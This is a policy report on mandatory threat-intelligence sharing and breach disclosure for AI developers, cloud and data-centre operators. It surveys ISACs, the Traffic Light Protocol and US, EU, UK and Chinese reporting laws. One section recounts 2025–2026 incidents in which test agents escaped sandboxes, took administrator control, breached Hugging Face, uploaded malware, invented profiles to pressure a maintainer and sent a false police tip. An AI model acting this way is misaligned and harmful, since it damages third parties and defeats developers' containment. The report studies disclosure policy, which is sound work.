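# Compulsory Threat-Intelligence Sharing and Breach Disclosure Among AI Companies and Governments

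## What AI companies and governments could share, and what each can see

Threat-intelligence sharing is the exchange of information about attackers between the organisations they attack or might attack. Breach disclosure means telling a regulator, customers or the public that a company's security has failed. Banks, power companies and hospitals do both, partly by choice and partly because they must. It is now a policy question whether the companies that build, host and run AI systems should have to do the same, above all in the United States, where the leading developers and most of their computers are.

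AI infrastructure covers data centres, chips, cloud services, model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and the repositories from which people download code and models. Different companies own these parts and depend on one another. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) begins its case for federal protection by arguing that weaknesses span several companies, so no single company can defend against them alone. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, whose members get priority for federal help, and that AI is not one of them.

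### What each layer can see

Each company keeps logs of its own machines and customers, but no one has a combined log. This leaves a visibility gap between what happens across AI infrastructure and what any one defender or government can see.

| Who | What it can observe | What it usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator | Break-ins at the site, power and cooling faults, tampering with hardware | What a tenant's software is doing, or who has misused a tenant's login |
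| Cloud provider | Logins, access rights, storage and network activity on its own platform | The same intruder or flaw at a rival cloud |
| Model developer | Accounts, prompts and outputs on its own service; access to its own weights | Abuse of other developers' models, or of downloaded copies of its own |
| Model repository | Who uploads and downloads, and what the files contain | What anyone does with a file after downloading it |
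| Company that deploys a model | Its own users, and what the AI system did inside its network | Whether other customers have the same trouble, or whether the fault began upstream |
| Intelligence agency | Foreign groups, their aims and the machines they work from | Private companies' logs, unless it has legal access or a company hands them over |

Contracts move these lines about. A developer that has promised not to keep a customer's prompts, for instance, cannot search them a month later.

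Data-centre operators, at the bottom of the stack, are more likely to miss digital attacks than physical ones. An operator knows at once when a drone hits the building, as Iranian drones hit Amazon-owned data centres, but may never learn that somebody stole a tenant's password. No federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to data centres or leading the response to an attack on them, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

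Cloud providers see much more, because they run the identity systems that control access and the logging systems that investigators need afterwards. But each provider sees only its own systems. Atlantic Council (2026) found no mechanism for identifying flaws that several cloud platforms share. When a researcher finds a pattern of weakness at one provider, no systematic process exists for checking the others. Shared flaws are fairly likely, because independently built clouds often use the same open-source components. In July 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found such a flaw in a widely used Nvidia toolkit, and it affected customers whichever cloud they rented.

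A model developer can watch for abuse only on its own platform. Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening*, give the example of the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The company caught it because the attackers were using its platform, where its staff look for misuse. It would have seen nothing if they had used a rival's model. Abuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is even harder to detect, because the developer has no record of their use on private machines.

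Governments see different things from AI companies, and in some ways they see less. Egan and Nie write that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether a given cyberattack relied on new AI capabilities or on ordinary methods. Its agencies do, however, know about adversaries. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list what those agencies could give AI companies: profiles of hostile groups, analysis that ties an attack pattern to a particular adversary, warnings of operations under way, and intelligence on zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws for which the software's maker has no fix yet). Companies could send back incident reports, details of new kinds of attack and early signs of a coordinated campaign.

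### One stolen login at three companies

Suppose a thief has the login of a contractor who does maintenance for a cloud provider, a model developer and a model repository. On Monday morning the thief tries it at the cloud provider but fails the second security check. At noon the thief uses the same login at the developer, gets in for four minutes and opens one list of files. That evening the repository blocks a login attempt from an unfamiliar address. Each security team finds an ordinary explanation, such as the contractor travelling or having a new phone, and closes the ticket.

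The mundane explanations fail when the three entries are compared. The same contractor's name and internet address appeared at three companies in one day, and one of them, the developer, let the visitor in. The developer now needs to investigate a break-in, and the other two need to cancel a login.

The match carries much more information than its parts because it would rarely happen by chance. Suppose each company logs 500 failed or odd logins a day from unfamiliar addresses, drawn at random from a pool of a million. An address would then appear in all three logs on the same day about once every 8,000 days (500³ / 1,000,000² per day). Real traffic is not random, however. Automated scanners probe the whole internet, so they would fill up a list of shared addresses. The match is worth a phone call because the contractor's name appears next to the address, but that name is personal data, which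 a company's lawyers will be least willing to release.

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), the standard US guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same effect. Observations that look unrelated become more valuable when analysts can correlate them with data from others. In one scenario, a retailer that shares nothing misses a theft of millions of card numbers for weeks. The card companies discover it because they can see across shops and notice that the defrauded customers had all bought from the same one. The retailer then does not share how the attack worked, and several other retailers are breached in the same way. The guide's scenarios are teaching examples, so they show that pooling can work but give little evidence of how often it does.

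Companies often want to contribute anonymously, and will share more if they can. But if nobody knows where three reports came from, nobody can be sure whether they are three independent sightings or one sighting repeated three times.

### Four kinds of information

People who argue about "information sharing" are often talking about different things, and the stolen login helps to separate them.

The address, the contractor's name and the pattern of short visits are threat intelligence, meaning information about an attacker that helps someone else detect or block them. Specialists use the term more narrowly. Johnson and colleagues at NIST call a raw trace such as an address an "indicator" and a description of how an attacker behaves "tactics, techniques, and procedures", and they reserve "intelligence" for material that someone has analysed and put in context. Policy writing tends to use "threat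 intelligence" for all three.

An incident report describes what happened to the victim. The developer would say when the intruder got in, which systems they reached and what the developer has done since, usually in confidence to an authority. The report may or may not contain threat intelligence, and even a full report helps other potential targets, such as a repository, only if the authority passes on the parts they can use.

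Vulnerability disclosure concerns a weakness in a product, whether or not anyone has exploited it. If the developer's login software had a flaw, the finder would normally tell the maker first and publish once a fix existed. Public catalogues then list the flaw under a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. In March 2026, by Atlantic Council's count, the US National Vulnerability Database held 339,010 entries, and 1,551 of them were on the government's shorter list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Cloud services fit this system badly. Providers do not disclose every flaw that they can fix without customers' help, and a flaw with no CVE number cannot go on the shorter list, even if attackers have used it.

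In July 2026, the White House announced an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. AI models now find software flaws faster than people can sort them, and Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, quotes an official who said the aim was to stop companies from scanning for and fixing the same flaws twice. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds that participation is voluntary and that the intended partners are AI developers and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse's stated scope is software flaws, so a developer could participate fully without telling anyone that an intruder had been inside its own network.

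Finally, public disclosure gives customers, investors or the general public an account of an incident. It reaches people whom confidential channels would not, including independent researchers and small companies outside any sharing group. The attacker can read it too, so its timing matters more than that of a private warning.

### Who tells whom

Information can move in four directions. Companies can share it with each other, as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to do. Companies can also report it to the government, either under a legal duty or voluntarily. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published a playbook for AI providers, developers and adopters who want to report voluntarily. The government can share information with companies, and anyone, including hobbyist researchers, can disclose it to the public.

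Secrecy makes it harder for governments to share information with companies. Agencies may classify what they know, and Johnson and colleagues note that clearances are slow and expensive to get and that many companies employ foreign citizens who cannot hold one. This is a significant problem for AI developers, whose research staff are international. The guide also describes a scenario in which the exchange goes well. A federal response team learns that a foreign group is attacking aviation companies and sends the companies indicators. Some of them use these to find and stop attacks, discover new indicators in the process, and send those back. The team removes the companies' names and warns other firms.

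Much of this exchange runs through an ISAC, or Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The idea dates from a presidential directive of May 1998, after which the federal government asked each critical infrastructure sector to set up its own, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. Some existed by 1999. ISACs are typically nonprofits set up by infrastructure owners and operators, and the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight* stresses that they belong to the private sector, not the federal government. Members report what they have seen, and the centre's analysts check it against other members' reports and send the result to the membership, often with advice on what to do. Most ISACs can take reports and issue warnings around the clock. Finance, water and health care have ISACs, but AI did not yet have one in February 2026, when Nextgov's *AI info-sharing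 center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) described a planned one.

In the example, an ISAC would have brought the three log entries together. None of the three companies had a reason to call the other two about a failed login, but each could have reported its own to the ISAC.

What keeps members willing to send that line is some control over where it goes next. The usual tool is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender puts on a message. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it, and FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines the labels in version 2.0 as follows:

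- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. At a meeting, that means the people in the room.
- TLP:AMBER may go to others in the recipient's organisation and to its clients, if they need to know. TLP:AMBER+STRICT keeps it inside the organisation.
- TLP:GREEN may go round the recipient's community, such as security staff across a sector, but not through any public channel.
- TLP:CLEAR may go to anyone.

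A recipient who wants to share more widely must get the sender's explicit permission. The protocol defines "clients" as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation, so on a strict reading, a developer that sells access to a language model could not forward an AMBER warning to the businesses that built products on the model. The protocol is also a convention among people who trust each other. FIRST says the labels have no effect on freedom-of-information laws, so marking a report RED does not protect it from a records request once a company sends it to a public agency.

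### Degrees of compulsion

The mildest duty a law can impose is to notify one authority. The main US example is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which requires critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours. The requirement doesn't take effect until detailed regulations are issued, and ExecutiveGov reported that the administration had delayed them until May 2026. A heavier duty would require a company to share threat intelligence with other companies, including competitors. A duty to publish, like the one stock-market rules place on listed companies after a serious incident, is heavier still.

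Most existing mandates require notifying one authority, so the benefit to other defenders depends on what that authority does with the report. A more severe duty is also not necessarily more useful. A company can satisfy a duty to publish with two carefully worded paragraphs that contain no usable indicators, while a narrow duty to pass on addresses and file fingerprints within a day might embarrass the company less and help other defenders more.

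A safe harbour promises a company that information it shares in a set way will not count against it, but does not require it to share. The United States has one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which is separate from the agency with the same initials. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) calls the act a legal shield for companies that share indicators with each other and with the government. The act lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then revived it for short periods, one of them running to September 2026.

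The debate over AI infrastructure has three main positions. Supporters of compulsion argue that the law must require companies to share threat intelligence and disclose breaches, because companies will otherwise keep quiet about whatever embarrasses them. Supporters of voluntary sharing argue that companies will share more, and sooner, if the law protects them when they do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) attributes roughly this approach to the Trump administration. Opponents of sending more information to governments argue that a central store of information about companies' weaknesses is dangerous, because others may steal it and officials may use it for purposes the companies never agreed to. Some groups support both compulsory and voluntary measures. In a single brief, the Atlantic Council calls for mandatory transparency for cloud providers and asks Congress to renew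 CISA 2015.

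## How the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 came to light

Roughly a dozen AI security incidents became public between November 2025 and October 2026. In one, hackers misused a commercial model. In almost all the others, nobody intended an attack. A developer or tester was testing a model, and the model did something to a real computer system that belonged to someone else. The models in these tests ran as agents, meaning that software let them take one action after another without a person approving each step.

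### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Chinese hackers had used its coding tool to target 30 companies and government agencies around the world. Egan and Nie describe this as the first known large-scale cyber campaign to run with minimal human involvement. Anthropic detected the campaign itself and disclosed it voluntarily.

The targets, unlike Anthropic, could see only the traffic arriving on their own networks. It is hard to tell from that traffic who is behind an attack, let alone which model they are using. Egan and Nie point out that governments struggle to explain even ordinary failures. When Australia's online census crashed within hours in 2016, people suspected a foreign state. Investigators took months to find that an amateur had taken down a badly built system.

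### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a public repository of AI models and datasets. On Thursday 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the live systems that serve its users. The company's own monitoring had detected the intruder earlier that week, after it had moved through several internal systems over the weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the intruder got in, what the company had fixed, and how staff had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

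But Hugging Face could not say who had done it. Its staff did not know which model powered the agents, or even whether it was a commercial model or a downloaded one. They had first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but safety filters that could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker blocked the requests, so they used an open-weight model on their own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the breach with the company's own tests.

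OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection partly by luck. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research network, but nothing at that point suggested a link to Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face logins among files that agents had stored in an account at an outside service. They called Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of the same logins. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. As in the previous section's example of the stolen login, each company held part of the evidence. OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the server name, so it is unclear whether an earlier call could have settled the matter.

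In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That wording is generous to OpenAI, because the alert of 19 July concerned its own network and came six days after the Hugging Face attack had ended and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

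OpenAI had also had earlier warnings, all of which its August report records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to those of May and June:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test of hacking ability, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue.
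- On 5 July, after a piece of internal software had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline that day.

The next day OpenAI told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw the agents had used. Testing restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

Before the breach, OpenAI followed the well-established custom of telling a software maker about a software flaw, and did so within a day. Its report mentions no similar message to anyone outside the company about agents getting out of their tests. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed, or why it mattered. A reporting duty would have produced little information in June unless it had somehow reached the on-call staff, who had the facts and judged them unimportant.

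Much of this is still OpenAI's own account. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The groups published their review on 26 August. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face; people had previously assumed that only one or two had. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The review did not cover the warnings of May and June, so no outsider has published a check on what OpenAI's staff saw then or why they carried on.

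Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, say that state reporting laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to disclose any of this. Soon after the first statement, they listed questions it had not answered, including whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before and how quickly it had detected this one. The answers came on 26 August, 36 days after the statement. In between, OpenAI released corrections and additions. On 28 July it said that the agents had also used four accounts at four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests, and that it was still notifying the services' owners. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends such revisions because a dated correction preserves what a company knew at each point. That seems right, but anyone who read only the first statement missed most of what other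 developers needed to know.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for the same problem. By the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems from a test that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for the search, which makes this the clearest instance on record of one developer's report changing what another did.

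On 27 July Anthropic notified the three victims, one of which was a security company, and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environments. When it published on 30 July, it had managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

In that company's case, PyPI, the public registry for Python software, had part of the evidence. Claude had uploaded a malicious package there, and PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour. By then 15 systems had installed it. Malware from an unfamiliar account gave PyPI no particular reason to think of an AI developer's safety test.

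Anthropic had the evidence it needed from the start in its transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did in each test, but nobody had read the relevant ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company's monitoring earlier in the year had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For most evaluations, the company had reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. Whether anyone noticed the unexpected internet traffic as it happened is still an open question. The office of Rep. Casar, of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic about this in a letter of 10 August, and asked again because the company's reply did not address it.

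In August, while gathering material for METR to review, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that the first search had not covered. The batch included a fourth break-in, from January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model gained administrator access to a third party's system and read one person's private information. Anthropic disclosed the case in September.

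All four of these tests ran in environments built by Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* rightly treats them as a single problem in the supply chain for evaluations. A contractor that builds tests for AI developers is well placed to notice a fault that no single client would see, but in this case Irregular did not know about the fault either.

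Anthropic emphasises that its incidents differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI's models broke out through an unknown software flaw, while Claude used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. This difference matters to the engineers fixing the problem, but less to the question of warning the public. Anthropic's agents reached real systems during tests in January and April, and OpenAI's did so in May, but no developer told the public until 21 July. Axios reports that Meta has since said one of its models also hacked a real system during testing.

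An earlier warning might have prevented later incidents, but not those that had already happened. If OpenAI had alerted other developers on 27 June, when its monitoring tool first raised the alarm, the warning would have come 24 days before its actual statement. If Anthropic had then reacted just as fast, it would have found the April break-in around the end of June, still about two months late.

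### Cases that outsiders found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its cases in its own tests. In early August it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. AISI had deliberately given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access. An oversight letter from Rep. Casar's office summarises the worst episode, in which the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online profiles to pressure the project's maintainer.

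In another case, a report of 4 September described a swarm of agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. This was a disclosure only in a weak sense, since the company was confirming what others had already published.

OpenAI itself reported some incidents on government websites. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the company said its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Transluce, an independent research lab, separately recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's site by agents it believed were linked to OpenAI.

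### The visa forms and the police tip

After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic widened its search from hacking tests to any test in which Claude could have reached the internet. In late September it found some milder cases. Claude had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was meant to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice form did not load. In a separate test, another Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

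The model sent the tip to the police on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the department heard about it on 7 October. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that the website's spam filter had stopped the message before any detective read it. The police still complained about how long Anthropic had taken.

Sources disagree on when the visa forms were submitted. PJ Media, relying on a State Department official, puts 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, drawing on other press reports, puts both months in 2026. Hoefer gives the months without a year. PJ Media is a partisan outlet, but it cites a better-placed source. The year matters because the August 2025 date would mean that those 19 forms went unnoticed for more than a year.

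Anthropic notified the agencies voluntarily, just before the White House announced on 9 October that such notice was "not optional". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* says that the company's public report left out the names of the outside bodies, at the request of some of them. The omission is therefore not a simple case of a company hiding its mistakes from the people it harmed. The public learned about the Philadelphia incident from the city's police, and about the visa forms from the State Department and *The New York Times*.

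### How long it took

The table covers cases where at least the month of the event is public. It shows a range where a company has given only a month or part of a month as the date.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Victim or authority told | Publication | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet | By 26 May 2026 | About 26 May, by OpenAI staff | None reported | 26 August | About 0 days | n/a | 92 days |
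| Hugging Face breach, as Hugging Face saw it | 11–13 July 2026 | 13–15 July, by Hugging Face | Law enforcement, by 16 July | 16 July | 2–4 days | 3 days at most | 5 days |
| Hugging Face breach, traced to OpenAI | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July, by OpenAI with Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 0 days | 10 days |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins (earliest case) | April 2026 | 24 July, by Anthropic | 27 July | 30 July | 85–114 days | 3 days | 91–120 days |
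| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January 2026 | August, by Anthropic | Not public | September | 6–8 months | n/a | 7–9 months |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September, by Anthropic | 7 October | 9 October | 72 days | 9 days | 83 days |
| Visa forms (19) | August 2025 or August 2026 | Late September 2026, by Anthropic | 8 October | 9 October | About 13 months or 1 month | 1–2 weeks | About 14 months or 2 months |
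| Visa form (1) | May 2026 | Late September, by Anthropic | 8 October | 9 October | 4–5 months | 1–2 weeks | 4–5 months |

Anthropic took months to identify the incidents, but once it had identified one, it told the victim within about two weeks, and sometimes within three days. The deadline in a standard reporting law runs from when the company learns of the event, so it would not shorten most of this delay. If Anthropic had been under a 72-hour deadline, the Philadelphia police would have heard on day 75 instead of day 81. A requirement to read the transcripts every week would have saved far more time.

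The first row is the exception. OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet almost immediately, but the public did not learn the dates until three months later. Someone still had to decide that what the team had seen was an incident.

These lags are not unusual in ordinary cybersecurity. Egan and Nie cite a reported average of eight months for an organisation to identify and contain a data breach. Hugging Face did remarkably well to take only a few days. It is the only victim in the table known to have caught the intrusion itself, but it needed OpenAI's help to learn where the attack had come from.

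### The incidents nobody has reported

Every case here is one that somebody noticed, recognised and chose to publish, so the sample is skewed in several directions and is a poor guide to how common such incidents are.

The true typical lag is probably longer than the one in the table, perhaps by a lot, because the table can include a recent incident only if someone found it quickly. If ten incidents happened in the same month, and companies found five after a month and the other five after a year, a table drawn up two months later would show only the first five. Every lag in it would be one month, and a reader would conclude that companies find incidents quickly. Anthropic's January case would itself be missing from the table if the company had not happened on the extra batch of transcripts.

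Incident counts are also a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic has the most entries in the table, but it also searched 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web. In its first review, it found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. No other developer has published a comparable figure. A developer with no reported incidents may have safer models, or it may not have looked. Arnold and Llerena point out that, while reporting stays voluntary, companies that come forward attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

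The proportion of accidents to attacks in this sample is also unreliable. Most of the incidents are accidents in tests, and only one is deliberate misuse. But developers keep detailed transcripts of their own tests and can search them months later, while a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private machine leaves no such record with anyone who would want to publish it. The sample would therefore look much the same whether deliberate attacks were rare or very common.

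Public reports of near misses are even rarer. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that an agent which "probes a boundary and fails never gets published". This is a slight overstatement, since Transluce published the failed attempt on the Education Department's site, and the Philadelphia tip became public even though a spam filter blocked it. But both involved an outside organisation's website. An agent that tries to leave its own test environment, fails and returns to its task affects nobody outside the company, and outsiders would hear of it only if the company chose to tell them.

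## What AI companies must report today

Most of the developers in the previous section disclosed their incidents by choice. Two kinds of law could make such disclosure compulsory. AI laws in three US states and the European Union require the developer of a model to report certain things the model does. Cybersecurity laws require an organisation to report a break-in to its own systems, regardless of who or what broke in. Neither kind neatly fits an incident in which one company's model damages another company's systems.

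| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour cases, police or another suitable authority | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Same definition | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
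| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium and large cloud and data-centre operators, among others | "Significant incident" | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, one month for a final report | National response team or regulator | For essential entities, a ceiling of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
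| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Cloud, data-centre and managed-service providers, among others | Incidents with, or capable of, a significant impact | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Regulator and National Cyber Security Centre | Up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| China's incident-reporting measures, in force since November 2025 | Network operators in China | Incidents graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 to 4 hours | Cyberspace regulator, police or sector authority | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law |
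| US CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | About 316,000 critical infrastructure entities | "Substantial" cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | CISA | Subpoena, then court action |
| White House demand, October 2026 | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | Those affected, the government and the public | None stated |

### One definition in three states

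California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena point out that they define the term identically. A developer must report in four situations:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.
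- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, if a foreign government stole the weights of the best model in California and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to tell the state. Arnold and Llerena argue that a state will already know about most events that kill or injure large numbers of people, so requiring reports only after such events produces little new information. They would require developers to report weight theft and loss of control even when these cause no harm.

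The required report is short. According to the copy of the statute in the legal database CounselStack, the state's reporting form must include the date, a short and plain statement of what happened, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and the reasons it qualifies. Having to give reasons probably discourages borderline reports. To file under the deception heading, a company has to explain in writing why its model deceived it and why this makes a catastrophe more likely. A lawyer who can find any reasonable argument that the incident doesn't qualify will prefer to send nothing. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but the law does not require this.

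California's 15-day reporting period runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. An analysis by the California Legislature describes it as running from the incident itself. Anthropic discovered its April break-in on 24 July. If that incident had met the definition, the deadline would have been 8 August under the statute, but in May under the analysis's wording, before Anthropic knew about it.

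California's Attorney General enforces the act, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and the bill tracker BillTrack50 lists a maximum penalty of $1 million. The statute's penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would therefore have a duty to report but would face no fine for failing to do so.

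California may pass the reports it receives to its legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Other AI companies are not on that list. A model repository that could use a warning would have to rely on a federal agency receiving the report and choosing to pass on the useful part. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests. The public will instead get an annual summary with names removed. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. Because so few companies train frontier models, a careful reader may be able to identify them unless the summary is very vague.

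Some state laws restrict sharing even more. States also collect, or will collect, developers' assessments of the risks from models the developers use internally, and Arnold and Llerena complain that some of the laws stop states from passing these assessments on. Their example is information that an Illinois agency can't share with the federal government, which is usually the body that could act on it.

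SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal reporting standard in place of California's if the state's Office of Emergency Services has approved the substitution. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's reporting rules and aims at catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard and then fails to do so violates California law. Federal officials could therefore write a voluntary reporting standard, and California could enforce it against any developer that had opted in.

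### Europe's shorter deadlines

The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

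"Without undue delay" is vague, so the code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines in days. They run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company
- ten days for a death
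- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Europe therefore requires AI companies to report a stolen model sooner than a death. An early warning could help the recipient limit the damage, since the thief may still be copying files or may be about to use the model.

Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires much more detail than California does. A signatory must describe the chain of events, the harm, the evidence that its model was involved, and its response. Later reports must include a root-cause analysis and any connected patterns its monitoring has detected, including near misses. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

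The Article 55 duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it since 2 August 2026. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with authorities in countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. If the United States signed such an agreement, US agencies could learn about an American developer's incident from the Commission.

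Cloud and data-centre operators have separate duties under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. They must report incidents that cause or could cause severe disruption or financial loss for themselves, or considerable damage to others. Because this includes incidents that could cause harm, it covers some events that would not have to be reported under the state AI laws until someone was hurt. The thresholds for these sectors are specific. For example, a cloud provider must report a complete outage of more than 30 minutes.

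Under NIS2, the national response team should also answer the company's initial warning within 24 hours where possible, with first feedback and, if the company wants it, advice on what to do. If the incident affects several member states, the authorities must tell the other affected states and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting company may also have to tell its customers. An AI developer that rents computers from a cloud provider could therefore learn of a break-in at the provider, but the directive does not oblige the provider to tell the developer's competitors.

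### Britain and China

Britain regulates cloud providers under its Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, and they must report a serious incident to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours. In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to widen these rules. It would add data centres above a certain size and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and would require a first notice within 24 hours. Providers would have to report incidents that could have a significant impact, as well as those that have disrupted a service, and tell the customers likely to be affected. The bill would cover a model developer only if it also ran one of the listed services, so training a dangerous model, or an agent escaping from a test, would not in itself be reportable.

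China's deadlines are the shortest by far. The Cyberspace Administration's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to companies that build or run networks in China, or provide services over them. Operators of critical information infrastructure must report incidents graded "relatively major" or worse within one hour. Most other companies must report such incidents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration within four hours. A leak of more than a million people's data, or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000), is enough for an incident to be graded "relatively major". The company can send the basic facts first and the rest later, but it must file a full report within 30 days after dealing with the incident.

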